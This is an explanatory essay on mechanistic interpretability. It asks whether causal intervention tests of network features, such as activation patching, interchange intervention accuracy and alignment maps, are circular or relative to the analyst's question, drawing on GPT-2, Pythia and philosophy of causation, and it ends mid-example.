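# Do causal tests of neural network features depend on the analyst's task and hypothesis?

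## How a causal test of a feature works, and the five choices it needs

A neural network computes its output in many small arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. A language model takes in text, split into words or word fragments called tokens, and outputs a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and update it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons (single entries in a vector of activations) are components, which the architecture fixes before training begins. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have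 studied closely, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by what its parts compute. Components such as neurons may not be the right parts to study, because one neuron may contribute to several unrelated computations and one quantity may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore speak of features, which are variables inside a network that they propose as units of its computation, whether or not these match components. What qualifies a variable as a feature is "hotly debated", according to Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

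### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest criterion counts a variable as a feature if its value correlates with some property of the input, such as the grammatical number of a noun. Researchers have often applied this criterion with probing classifiers, small auxiliary models trained to predict a property from the activations. But a network can hold information that it never uses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, notes that probing studies often did not verify their claims causally. It gives the example of a model that refuses a request, where the refusal might depend on an internal concept of toxicity or on the mere mention of a demographic group. Both could correlate with refusals, but a model that relies on toxicity is much more likely to behave well on new inputs.

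In indirect object identification, a language model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". A competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than repeating "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The paper attributes this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to be responsible for it, that contains 26 attention heads. At the last token, the name mover heads near the end of the circuit attend to "Mary", meaning they read mostly from its position, and copy the name to the output.

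A head with the same attention pattern in another model may not be a name mover there. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found the pattern in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters that completes 90.4% of such sentences correctly. The most selective head put about twenty times as much attention on the indirect object as on either mention of the subject. Yet when Xu replaced the outputs of the five most selective heads with their average values, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The result is therefore weak evidence that the name-reading heads do harm, but good evidence that the model can manage without them. By comparison, removing heads that attend to the preceding token lowered accuracy by 82 points. The name-reading heads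 still have some effect, since removing a different group of late heads lowered accuracy by 33 points, and removing both groups together lowered it by 53.

Correct outputs are also a poor guide to what happens inside a model. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on indirect object identification. At the same threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer, while each of the other five needs two.

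### Interventions

The causal-role criterion asks for more than correlation: a variable is a feature if intervening on it has the effects that its supposed role predicts. An intervention sets an internal activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Write M(x) for the output of network M on input x, and h for the activation, or group of activations, under test. Then

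M(x | do(h = c))

stands for the output on x when the experimenter holds h at the value c. The "do" separates this from merely watching a run in which h happens to equal c. To put a number on the effect, the experimenter picks a metric m, for instance the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and computes m(M(x)) − m(M(x | do(h = c))). This difference is the indirect effect of h.

The choice of c decides what kind of experiment it is. An ablation is meant to remove the contribution of h, and c is then a baseline: zero, the mean of h over a reference set, or its value on another input (resampling). Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of h, and they used means instead. An interchange intervention takes c from a specific second input. If h(s) is the value of h on a source input s, the experimenter inserts that value into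 a run on a base input b:

M(b | do(h = h(s)))

Ablating h can show that it affects the output. To find out what information h carries, the experimenter can use an interchange intervention, because they can work out beforehand how the output should change.

In practice, researchers copy activations between a pair of prompts, a method called activation patching. The clean prompt here is the sentence about John and Mary. A corrupted prompt keeps its form but changes the names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for", where the right answer is John, or "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul bought flowers for", where there is no single right answer. Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from sentences like the second, which preserve the grammar but contain no repeated name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching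 clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original ones were necessary.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that GPT-2 small keeps track of where the repeated name stood in the opening clause.

The test starts with a candidate algorithm, a causal model with named intermediate variables. Wang and colleagues describe the task in three steps: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The middle step can use a variable V, which is "first" or "second" depending on the position of the repeated name. The algorithm then outputs the name in the other position. For the clean prompt, V is "first" and the output is Mary.

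The researcher must then say where V is in the network, using an alignment map, a function that specifies which activations, in which coordinates, carry each variable of the algorithm. A plausible location is the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, which turn the name movers' attention away from the subject. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the dominant part of their signal depends on whether the subject came first or second. So let h be the outputs of these four heads at the last token.

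For the swap, the base is the clean prompt, and the source is "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom bought flowers for", in which V is "second". The researcher runs the network on the source and stores h, then runs it on the base, replacing h with the stored value before the later layers run.

Setting V to "second" in the algorithm while keeping the base sentence yields the name in first place, so the predicted answer is John. If the network still answers Mary, the swap has not carried V across. If it answers Alice, the heads apparently carry a name rather than a position. The test can distinguish a position from a name because the source uses different names from the base sentence. If the source were "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for", the answer would be John on either hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues apply the same principle in some of their multiple-choice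 tests by changing both the position and the letter of the correct answer, so that each variable predicts a different output.

One swap is thin evidence, so the researcher repeats the procedure over a set D of base and source pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the candidate algorithm, A, predicts:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1{ M(b | do(h = h(s))) = A(b | do(V = V(s))) }, summed over all pairs (b, s) in D

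The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The output of M here means the answer M ranks highest. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that if base and source are always the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports scores of this kind for unmodified GPT-2 small, from three repetitions with 200 prompt pairs each. Accuracy was 0.995 when the name movers stood for the algorithm's output variable, and 0.645 when the S-inhibition heads stood for the intermediate variable. A control that used heads without a known role for the intermediate variable scored 0.01.

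Whether 0.645 is a pass depends on the cutoff. It is far above the control but below the 0.9 threshold that He and colleagues use for many of their claims about circuits. It is also hard to tell why a score is middling. The algorithm may be incomplete, since the S-inhibition heads carry information about which name recurs as well as where it stood. Other heads may hold part of the variable. Or the heads may be the right ones, but whole heads may be too coarse a unit. Mueller and colleagues got a closer fit on these same heads when they matched position and name to directions inside them. Their result on two-digit addition was harder to interpret. They looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one, and in one model, Gemma-2 2B, the scores were at chance. They suggest that the model may have no such variable or may represent it in a non-linear form that their methods could not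 find, but they could not tell from the test which explanation was right.

### Causal abstraction

These tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory in which an algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on both give matching results. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If the researcher substitutes that 9 for the intermediate sum in a computation on 1, 3 and 5, the algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14. If making the same swap with the corresponding hidden activation in the network also gives 14, that is some evidence for the hypothesis. An algorithm that adds the last two numbers first gives the same totals on every ordinary input, so comparing totals can't distinguish the two algorithms.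 The swap can, because the second algorithm would bring in 5 + 6 = 11 and return 1 + 11 = 12.

The exact relation holds only if every intervention within its scope matches. Geiger and colleagues show a case where it does, using a small hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, so they could check every interchange intervention, including the 531,441 that replace both intermediate variables at once. A language model accepts far too many inputs for an exhaustive check, so researchers test a sample and use interchange intervention accuracy as a graded version of the exact relation. The score holds for the distribution from which they sampled.

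### The five choices

Before any of this can produce a number, the analyst has to settle five things.

- The behaviour and the metric fix what the network is supposed to do and how to measure whether it still does it, including the cutoff for a pass.
- The input distribution fixes which sentences serve as bases and which as sources or corrupted prompts.
- The candidate algorithm fixes which intermediate variables there are to look for and what output each swap should produce.
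- The alignment map fixes which activations, in which coordinates, stand for each variable.
- The ablation baseline fixes what value goes in place of an activation when the aim is to remove its contribution.

These choices can change the result. Wang and colleagues used two measures on the same sentences and found that GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, but that the indirect object's average probability is 49%. Mueller and colleagues hold that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. They note that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test is about choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and methods of corruption can lead to different interpretations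 of the same model.

Views differ on whether a variable passing the test is a fact about the network or about these choices. One view is that the test is circular, because the analyst's hypothesis supplies what the test appears to find. Another is that the result is relative to a question, but objective once that question is fixed. A third is that researchers can find a task-independent criterion, meaning a causal rule that picks out features without anyone first naming a behaviour.

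## The case that the test is circular

Critics who call the causal-role criterion circular can mean three different things, and each needs its own answer.

The copied-role charge is that the analyst supplies the definition of the feature. In the test on GPT-2 small, the variable V stood for the position of the repeated name. If some activations pass the test, the analyst reports a feature for position. But that description came from the algorithm, so the analyst may seem to have found only what they supplied.

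One objection is that a variable can pass the test only if someone has proposed it. The real units of a network's computation may be variables nobody has thought of, and no number of successful swaps would reveal them.

The free-map charge concerns the alignment map, which ties each variable to activations. If the analyst may use any function as the map, some function may always make the favoured algorithm pass. Of the three charges, only this one would mean that the result was certain before the test began.

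### A borrowed role can still go unfilled

Every test of a hypothesis takes its prediction from the hypothesis. A plumber who suspects a leak in a certain pipe works out beforehand how a leak would change the pressure, but the pressure reading still depends on whether the pipe leaks. The test of a network is circular only if the network could not have produced a different result.

A causal test with a fixed alignment map can fail to support the analyst's hypothesis. In Senthil Kumar's control on GPT-2 small, heads without a known role almost never behaved as the algorithm predicted, and Mueller and colleagues found nothing in Gemma-2 2B that filled the role of a "carry the one" variable better than chance. The objection that the test merely copies a role from the hypothesis onto the model therefore fails, at least where the analyst has not tailored the map to the hypothesis.

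Passing the test supports a weaker conclusion than the variable's name may suggest. Interchange intervention accuracy compares the network with the algorithm only at the output. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that even a perfect score does not certify causal abstraction in the general sense, because the intermediate variables may still fail to match as required. An analyst can show that some activations affect the output as V should without showing that "position" is the best word for what they carry.

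### Variables that nobody proposed

The shortlist charge accurately describes current practice. A swap needs a predicted output, which comes from an algorithm that somebody has to write. According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, existing methods largely take the set of relevant variables from the modeller and do not test whether the variables left out have no effect.

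Analysts can at least find out where a proposal falls short. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swapping the proposed variable between them works in both directions. The resulting clusters separate inputs on which the proposal describes the network well from those on which it does not. A cluster of failures shows that something is missing, but the analyst still has to think of what it is.

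This objection holds, but it shows that the test is incomplete rather than circular. If V passes a fair test, untested variables do not invalidate the result. But the analyst can't conclude that V is the unit the network uses, because an untested rival might also have passed.

### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers met the free-map problem long before anyone ran swaps on a language model. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them). John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, explains that if Putnam and Searle were right, a human and a rock would have the same functional organisation, so having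 the right computational organisation could not be enough for having a mind.

Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun is in slightly different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, at four successive moments. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. This match was guaranteed, because the analyst chose the definitions after seeing the sequence.

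Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but exposes the need for a proper account of what it is to implement a computation. His account uses automata whose state is a list of components instead of a single label. A physical system implements such an automaton only if it divides into corresponding parts and the causal relations among those parts match the automaton's rule. The rule covers transitions that never took place, and the dictionary gives no reason to think that the rock would have moved to state A if it had been in state B at the first moment.

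*Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, disputes the appeal to what a system would have done. Shagrir objects that a single system can still implement several automata at once. Bishop's objection matters less for neural networks than for minds, since an analyst intervenes on a network to learn what it would do under changed conditions. Shagrir's objection applies directly to networks and gives the shortlist charge some philosophical support.

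An interchange intervention does not rule out trick translations, even though it appears to meet both of Chalmers's demands. It assigns each variable its own part of the network, and it checks transitions that would not otherwise have happened.

### A layer that seems to hold an XOR

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network's hidden layer only copies the two input bits, x1 and x2, and its later layers compute the XOR of x1 and x2. An analyst wrongly proposes that the hidden layer already holds the XOR, as a variable V, and that the later layers just pass V on.

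If the analyst works with the bits as they stand, the test can catch the mistake. When the base is (1,0) and the source is (1,1), V is 0 on the source, so the algorithm predicts that the output will change to 0. But replacing x1 with its value from the source leaves the layer at (1,0), and the output stays at 1. Swapping x1 gives the predicted output for only 8 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, those in which both have the same x2.

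Now suppose the analyst describes the same layer with the coordinates (u, x2), where u = x1 XOR x2. This loses no information, since x1 = u XOR x2. In the new coordinates the base is still (1,0), but the source is (0,1). Replacing the base's u with the source's gives (0,0), which decodes to x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. The later layers receive (0,0) and output 0, as predicted.

The same thing happens for every pair. Write u_s for the value of u on the source and b2 for the value of x2 on the base. After the swap, x1 decodes to u_s XOR b2, and the later layers compute

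(u_s XOR b2) XOR b2 = u_s

which is exactly what the algorithm predicts. The hypothesis passes all 16 swaps, although the layer never computed an XOR. The analyst's re-description did, once on the way in and once on the way out. In terms of the original bits, the swap comes down to an instruction to flip x1 whenever the XORs of base and source differ, and only someone who has already worked out both XORs can follow it.

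The analyst has still learned that flipping x1 at this layer controls the output. The error is to conclude that the layer had already done the computation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under corresponding interventions does not settle where in the network each variable of the algorithm is represented. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a similar circuit made of equality gates in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They grant that many people would deny that the circuit really implements the algorithm it appears to implement, but they accept it as an implementation in a minimal sense.

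### Why analysts re-describe activations at all

If analysts forbade re-description and swapped only whole neurons, the test would reject correct hypotheses as well as incorrect ones. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with two hidden neurons that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of the two. The output layer adds the neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

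Suppose the base is (0,1), the source is (1,1), and the analyst wants to swap in the source's first input. The algorithm predicts "true", since both inputs would then be 1. But swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". If the analyst first undoes the rotation, the two coordinates are the two inputs, and the swap gives the predicted answer. The first swap failed because of the analyst's choice of coordinates, even though the network was computing the right thing.

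Distributed alignment search, the method this paper introduced, looks for a suitable rotation automatically. It multiplies a layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), replaces some of the rotated coordinates with their values from the source input, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the matrix so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network and the algorithm stay frozen. The analyst still picks the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

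The copied-role charge is somewhat stronger again here, because the algorithm's predictions now shape the map as well as the test. It therefore matters whether such a search can fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried such a search on hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. They trained a network with three hidden layers until it made no errors, then tested three algorithms against it. All three give the right answer on every ordinary input but have different intermediate variables. The scores below are for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 rotated coordinates for each variable.

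| Intermediate variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair matches, and whether the right pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Since the answer is either "true" or "false", guessing would score about 0.5. The algorithm that stores the first object never scored above 0.55, whatever the size of the network or the number of coordinates. These scores come from the same data used to fit the matrix, which normally raises a hypothesis's score, so the test clearly rejects this algorithm. Rotation also helped. Without it, a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored at most 0.60 for the two-equality algorithm.

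In the same paper, however, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than chance. The search achieved nothing in small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-dimensional input. They took the experiment as a check that the method cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, yet the rise suggests that it can partly do so in wide networks.

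### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the analyst is no longer limited to rotations. In their set-up the alignment map may be any invertible function of a layer's activations. As before, each variable of the algorithm then gets its own coordinates, and the experimenter may insert only values that the network can itself produce, either on some input or after earlier swaps of the same kind. They prove that any algorithm for a task passes every such swap on any network that meets five assumptions:

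- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of finite strings of text and of digital images.
- The network is input-injective at every layer, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- It is output-surjective at every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the later layers rank that answer strictly first.
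- It has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every variable of the algorithm one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- It gives the correct answer on every input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding errors, a transformer with random weights is input-injective with probability 1. Output-surjectivity can fail in language models whose vocabulary is too large for the final layer to separate, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

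The last assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that also solve the task, so they must give the same answers as the network on all ordinary inputs. Nobody can use the theorem to show that a network that adds numbers is multiplying them. The theorem applies only to the choice among algorithms that reach the same answers in different ways, which is the choice analysts use interventions to make.

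The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Different inputs always lead to different activations, so the activations at any layer identify the input. There are only countably many such activation patterns, so a single real number can label them all. The layer can therefore be re-described so that each coordinate identifies the input on its own. Sutter and colleagues assign one of these coordinates to each variable and use a lookup table to recover the variable's value from it.

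Next they deal with the swaps. If one coordinate identifies the source input and the rest identify the base, the combination never occurs in an ordinary run. Nothing yet determines which activations it should decode to, so they choose activations from which the later layers give the answer that the algorithm predicts. Output-surjectivity guarantees that at least one such setting exists, and because networks are continuous functions, there are then uncountably many. Each combination can therefore have its own setting, which keeps the map invertible.

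The map in the proof is a list of special cases built with full knowledge of the network and the algorithm, whereas the misleading map in the XOR example followed a short formula. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because it holds even for a system that must divide into parts and respond correctly to interventions.

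### How much flexibility it takes in practice

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the search is for the best ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a small neural network whose computation can run backwards. Adding layers or widening them makes it more flexible.

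On hierarchical equality, the linear map reproduced the 2023 pattern for the two algorithms based on equality, in which scores fell sharply by the third layer. A ten-layer RevNet scored close to 100% on both at every layer. An analyst would therefore have concluded from rotations, but not from RevNets, that the equality variables are accessible early and fade later. With the most flexible map, even networks with random weights scored above 80%.

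Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with all three maps, which looks like a counterexample to the theorem. But Sutter and colleagues found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same hidden activations, so the activations seem to contain the information about the first object. The RevNet scored over 99% on its training examples when trained on only 1,000, but did not get past 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. They infer that a perfect map exists but is too complicated for a RevNet of that size.

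They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text stops just before naming the person Kristi gives it to. The model's answer is whichever of the two names it ranks higher. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. This is the same variable V as in the earlier test on GPT-2 small, but here they swapped half of the coordinates of a middle layer instead of the outputs of four chosen heads.

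Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, yet the RevNet aligned the algorithm with models of every size. It reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models scored lower when fully trained than with random weights. The paper suggests that their activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

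The theorem does not cover these failing models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. They can still score well because the score counts only runs with a swap. On an ordinary run, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the model is as bad at the task as before. A swap produces a new combination of coordinates, and the RevNet can be trained to decode that combination into whatever activations make the later layers favour the right name. Pairs in which base and source are the same sentence would expose the failure, because on those pairs the score equals the model's ordinary accuracy.

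The amount of flexibility needed did fall with training. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, even at random initialization. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced, and the linear map came close to one only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the task. The simplest maps' scores therefore reflected that the network had learned something, unlike those of the eight-layer RevNet.

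### What survives of the free-map charge

The free-map charge is correct when the map is unrestricted. An analyst who can report only that some invertible function makes an algorithm pass has shown almost nothing about how the network gets its answers. Of the three charges, this is the only one that holds as a charge of circularity. It does not apply to every causal test, though, because an analyst who limits the map in advance can get a negative result.

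The best evidence for this comes from networks whose algorithm the experimenters knew. Sutter and colleagues used a task with two equivalent solutions, since "(a and b) or (b and c)" is always the same as "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to hold the intermediate variables of the first formula in its second layer. With a linear map, the first formula scored perfectly at that layer and the second scored about 0.75. They trained another network on the second formula, and again the right algorithm scored perfectly while the wrong one scored about 0.65. With a RevNet, which is a more flexible map, both algorithms scored at or near 100% on both networks. The linear test therefore identified the true algorithm each time, while the RevNet test could not distinguish the two. However, the training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, which suits linear maps. If a network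 stored its variables in some curved form, the linear test might wrongly reject the true algorithm.

Another defence is that a map can exist without the analyst being able to learn it. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test data used different sentences but the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the RevNet no longer produced an alignment with the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The perfect score on the random model therefore seems to have depended on the test names also appearing in the training data. This is a strong reply to the paper's most striking result, although it rests on one task and one model.

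A false hypothesis can still pass when the map is restricted to rotations. In the earlier example, the layer only copies x1 and x2. If the later layers compute the XOR as |x1 − x2|, which gives the same answers for bits, the analyst can rotate the layer so that one coordinate is proportional to x1 − x2, and swap that coordinate. The output then depends only on the difference taken from the source, so the false hypothesis passes all 16 swaps.

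Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. An algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal") scored 1.00 at layer 9. They then looked for further structure inside the coordinates that carried this variable, and could split them almost perfectly into a record of each word, with a score of up to 0.98. The apparent representation of entailment was two word identities stored together. The same check on hierarchical equality scored about 0.5, so in that network the equality variable was more than a copy of the objects. The researchers caught the mistake about entailment with a second causal test, but only because they thought to run it, so the shortlist charge applies here too.

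Causal abstraction does not specify which maps to allow. Researchers usually defend linear maps by citing the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions in the space of activations. There are known exceptions, such as small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers who used probing classifiers never resolved a similar argument over how complex a probe should be. In the Pythia results, they are inclined to trust the linear map because its score follows the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They recommend using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the features are linear, and otherwise accepting some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

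## The case that causal roles are relative to a question but objective

Defenders of the second view accept that the analyst makes all five choices, but hold that the result is still a fact about the network. On their account, the claim "this attention head matters" is incomplete until the analyst specifies a behaviour, a set of inputs and a value to compare with. The network then determines whether the completed claim is true.

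### A causal claim compares two states

The view draws on interventionism, a theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. It holds, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines the size of the effect, in a deterministic system, as a difference:

effect of X on Y = Y(do(X = x), B) − Y(do(X = x′), B)

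B is the background, meaning the values of Y's other causes. Suppose Y is X multiplied by Z. Raising X from 1 to 2 raises Y by 5 if Z is 5, and doesn't change Y if Z is 0. Both results are correct, though neither is the only effect of X, and neither depends on what anyone wants the answer to be.

The indirect effect of an activation has the same form. The normal value of the activation is x, the ablation baseline is x′, and the input sentence is part of the background. An analyst who compares a head's output with zero is therefore asking a different question from one who compares it with an average, and their answers can differ without either being wrong.

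Interventionism also faces a charge of circularity, because it defines causation in terms of interventions, and intervention is a causal notion. An intervention on X must not affect Y except through X. A drug trial fails this condition if patients recover because someone gave them a pill and not because of what was in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the experimenter needs to know about such other routes to Y, but doesn't need to know beforehand whether X causes Y. Likewise, an experimenter can overwrite an activation in a network without knowing what it does.

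### Functions relative to a capacity

In *Functional analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins gave an account of what it means for a part to have a function, and it fits this picture closely. He was writing about hearts and contractile vacuoles. In his account, scientists explain a capacity of a whole system by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts, organised in a certain way, and a part's function is whatever it contributes to that explanation.

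His definition explicitly includes the analyst's question. A part x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if x can φ in s and A adequately accounts for the capacity to ψ partly by appealing to this ability of x. On an assembly line that makes several products, one worker's skill may be irrelevant to the first product and essential to the second, but it would be odd to conclude that the worker's function is a matter of opinion.

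In the GPT-2 small example, ψ is completing the sentence with the right name, A is the candidate algorithm, and φ might be copying a name to the output. A name mover head has that function relative to this behaviour, but could have a different function relative to another behaviour.

Cummins saw that the definition might count too many things as functions. The heart makes a throbbing noise, which helps to explain the sound of the whole circulatory system, so making noise seems to be a function of the heart. He replied that such an analysis is of little interest, because an analysis explains more when the capacities it appeals to are much less sophisticated than the capacity it explains. The heart's capacity to throb is hardly less sophisticated than the circulatory system's. The definition therefore relies heavily on the word "adequately", and how adequately an analysis explains a capacity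 is a matter of degree.

### Which variables may enter the comparison

Interventionism has the same difficulty, since it counts anything that can take at least two values as a variable. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this is far too permissive. Her main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at any shade of red and now pecks at a scarlet target. Most people would say it pecked because the target was red. Woodward defends this answer with a principle of proportionality, according to which a good explanation cites a cause just specific enough for its effect.

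Franklin-Hall replies that the principle doesn't favour "red". A variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" matches the pecking as tightly as one with the values "red" and "not red", because the pigeon pecks at scarlet targets and not at cyan ones. If the variable must also cover every way the pecking could come about, the best explanation becomes "a red target, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum", which no scientist would offer. Preferring relationships that hold under many background conditions doesn't help either, because one can write the necessary conditions into each item on the list.

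Both kinds of bad variable have counterparts in neural networks. Testing an attention head on only one narrow pair of prompts is like comparing only scarlet with cyan. The alignment map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues resembles the long disjunction because it is a list of special cases.

Franklin-Hall considers two remedies and finds neither easy to justify. One admits only properties that are natural in some metaphysical sense. The other appeals to human interests, for example by preferring variables that people can manipulate. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism needs neither remedy, because moderately abstract explanations already strike the right balance between specificity and generality. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, would justify the choice of variables by the limits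 of the available measurements and modelling techniques. This justification is weaker for neural networks, where researchers can record and overwrite every activation.

Another problem is that the same system may have several correct descriptions. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) builds on a proof that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well and be translated into each other. He extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and asks whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could give a reason to choose one set over the other.

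Woodward holds that some variables are better than others for a given purpose, such as prediction or causal explanation, and that facts about the system determine which ones are better. Total cholesterol, for example, is a poor variable for explaining heart disease because it combines two kinds of cholesterol that affect the disease differently. Raising the total has no definite effect until someone specifies which kind to raise. According to *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, this ambiguity would remain even with no confounding and no random error. Exact causal abstraction excludes such variables because it requires all the activations that count as one value of a variable to have the same effect on the rest of the algorithm.

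This supports the claim that variable choice is not arbitrary. It doesn't answer Franklin-Hall, whose scarlet-or-cyan variable has perfectly definite effects.

Woodward has also tried to remove the relativity. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that he first defined causation relative to a set of variables, then dropped this for his most general notion of a cause. Under the later definition, X causes Y if X passes the test in at least one set of variables. Causal claims then no longer need to name a variable set, but they are weaker. Similarly, requiring only that at least one alignment map pass the test would bring back the free-map problem.

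### Implementation relative to a class of translations

Geiger, Harding and Icard make the relativity part of the definition. Their account uses grouping and translation. In grouping, the analyst assigns a set of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm and ignores the rest. For instance, if one neuron holds max(0, x1 − x2) and another holds max(0, x2 − x1), the two are equal exactly when x1 and x2 are equal, so together they can stand for a variable that records whether the inputs match. Translation is a reversible re-description of the network's variables, such as a rotation.

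Let C be the class of translations that the analyst is prepared to admit. Then

network L implements algorithm H relative to C if, for some translation τ in C, grouping the variables of τ(L) yields H

and every intervention on H has a counterpart in L with the same result. A claim of implementation that doesn't specify C is incomplete in the same way as a claim about an effect that doesn't specify a baseline.

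Their worked example is a circuit for the hierarchical equality task with four binary inputs, A1 to A4. It uses XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs match and 0 if they differ. The algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- output = XNOR(B1, B2)

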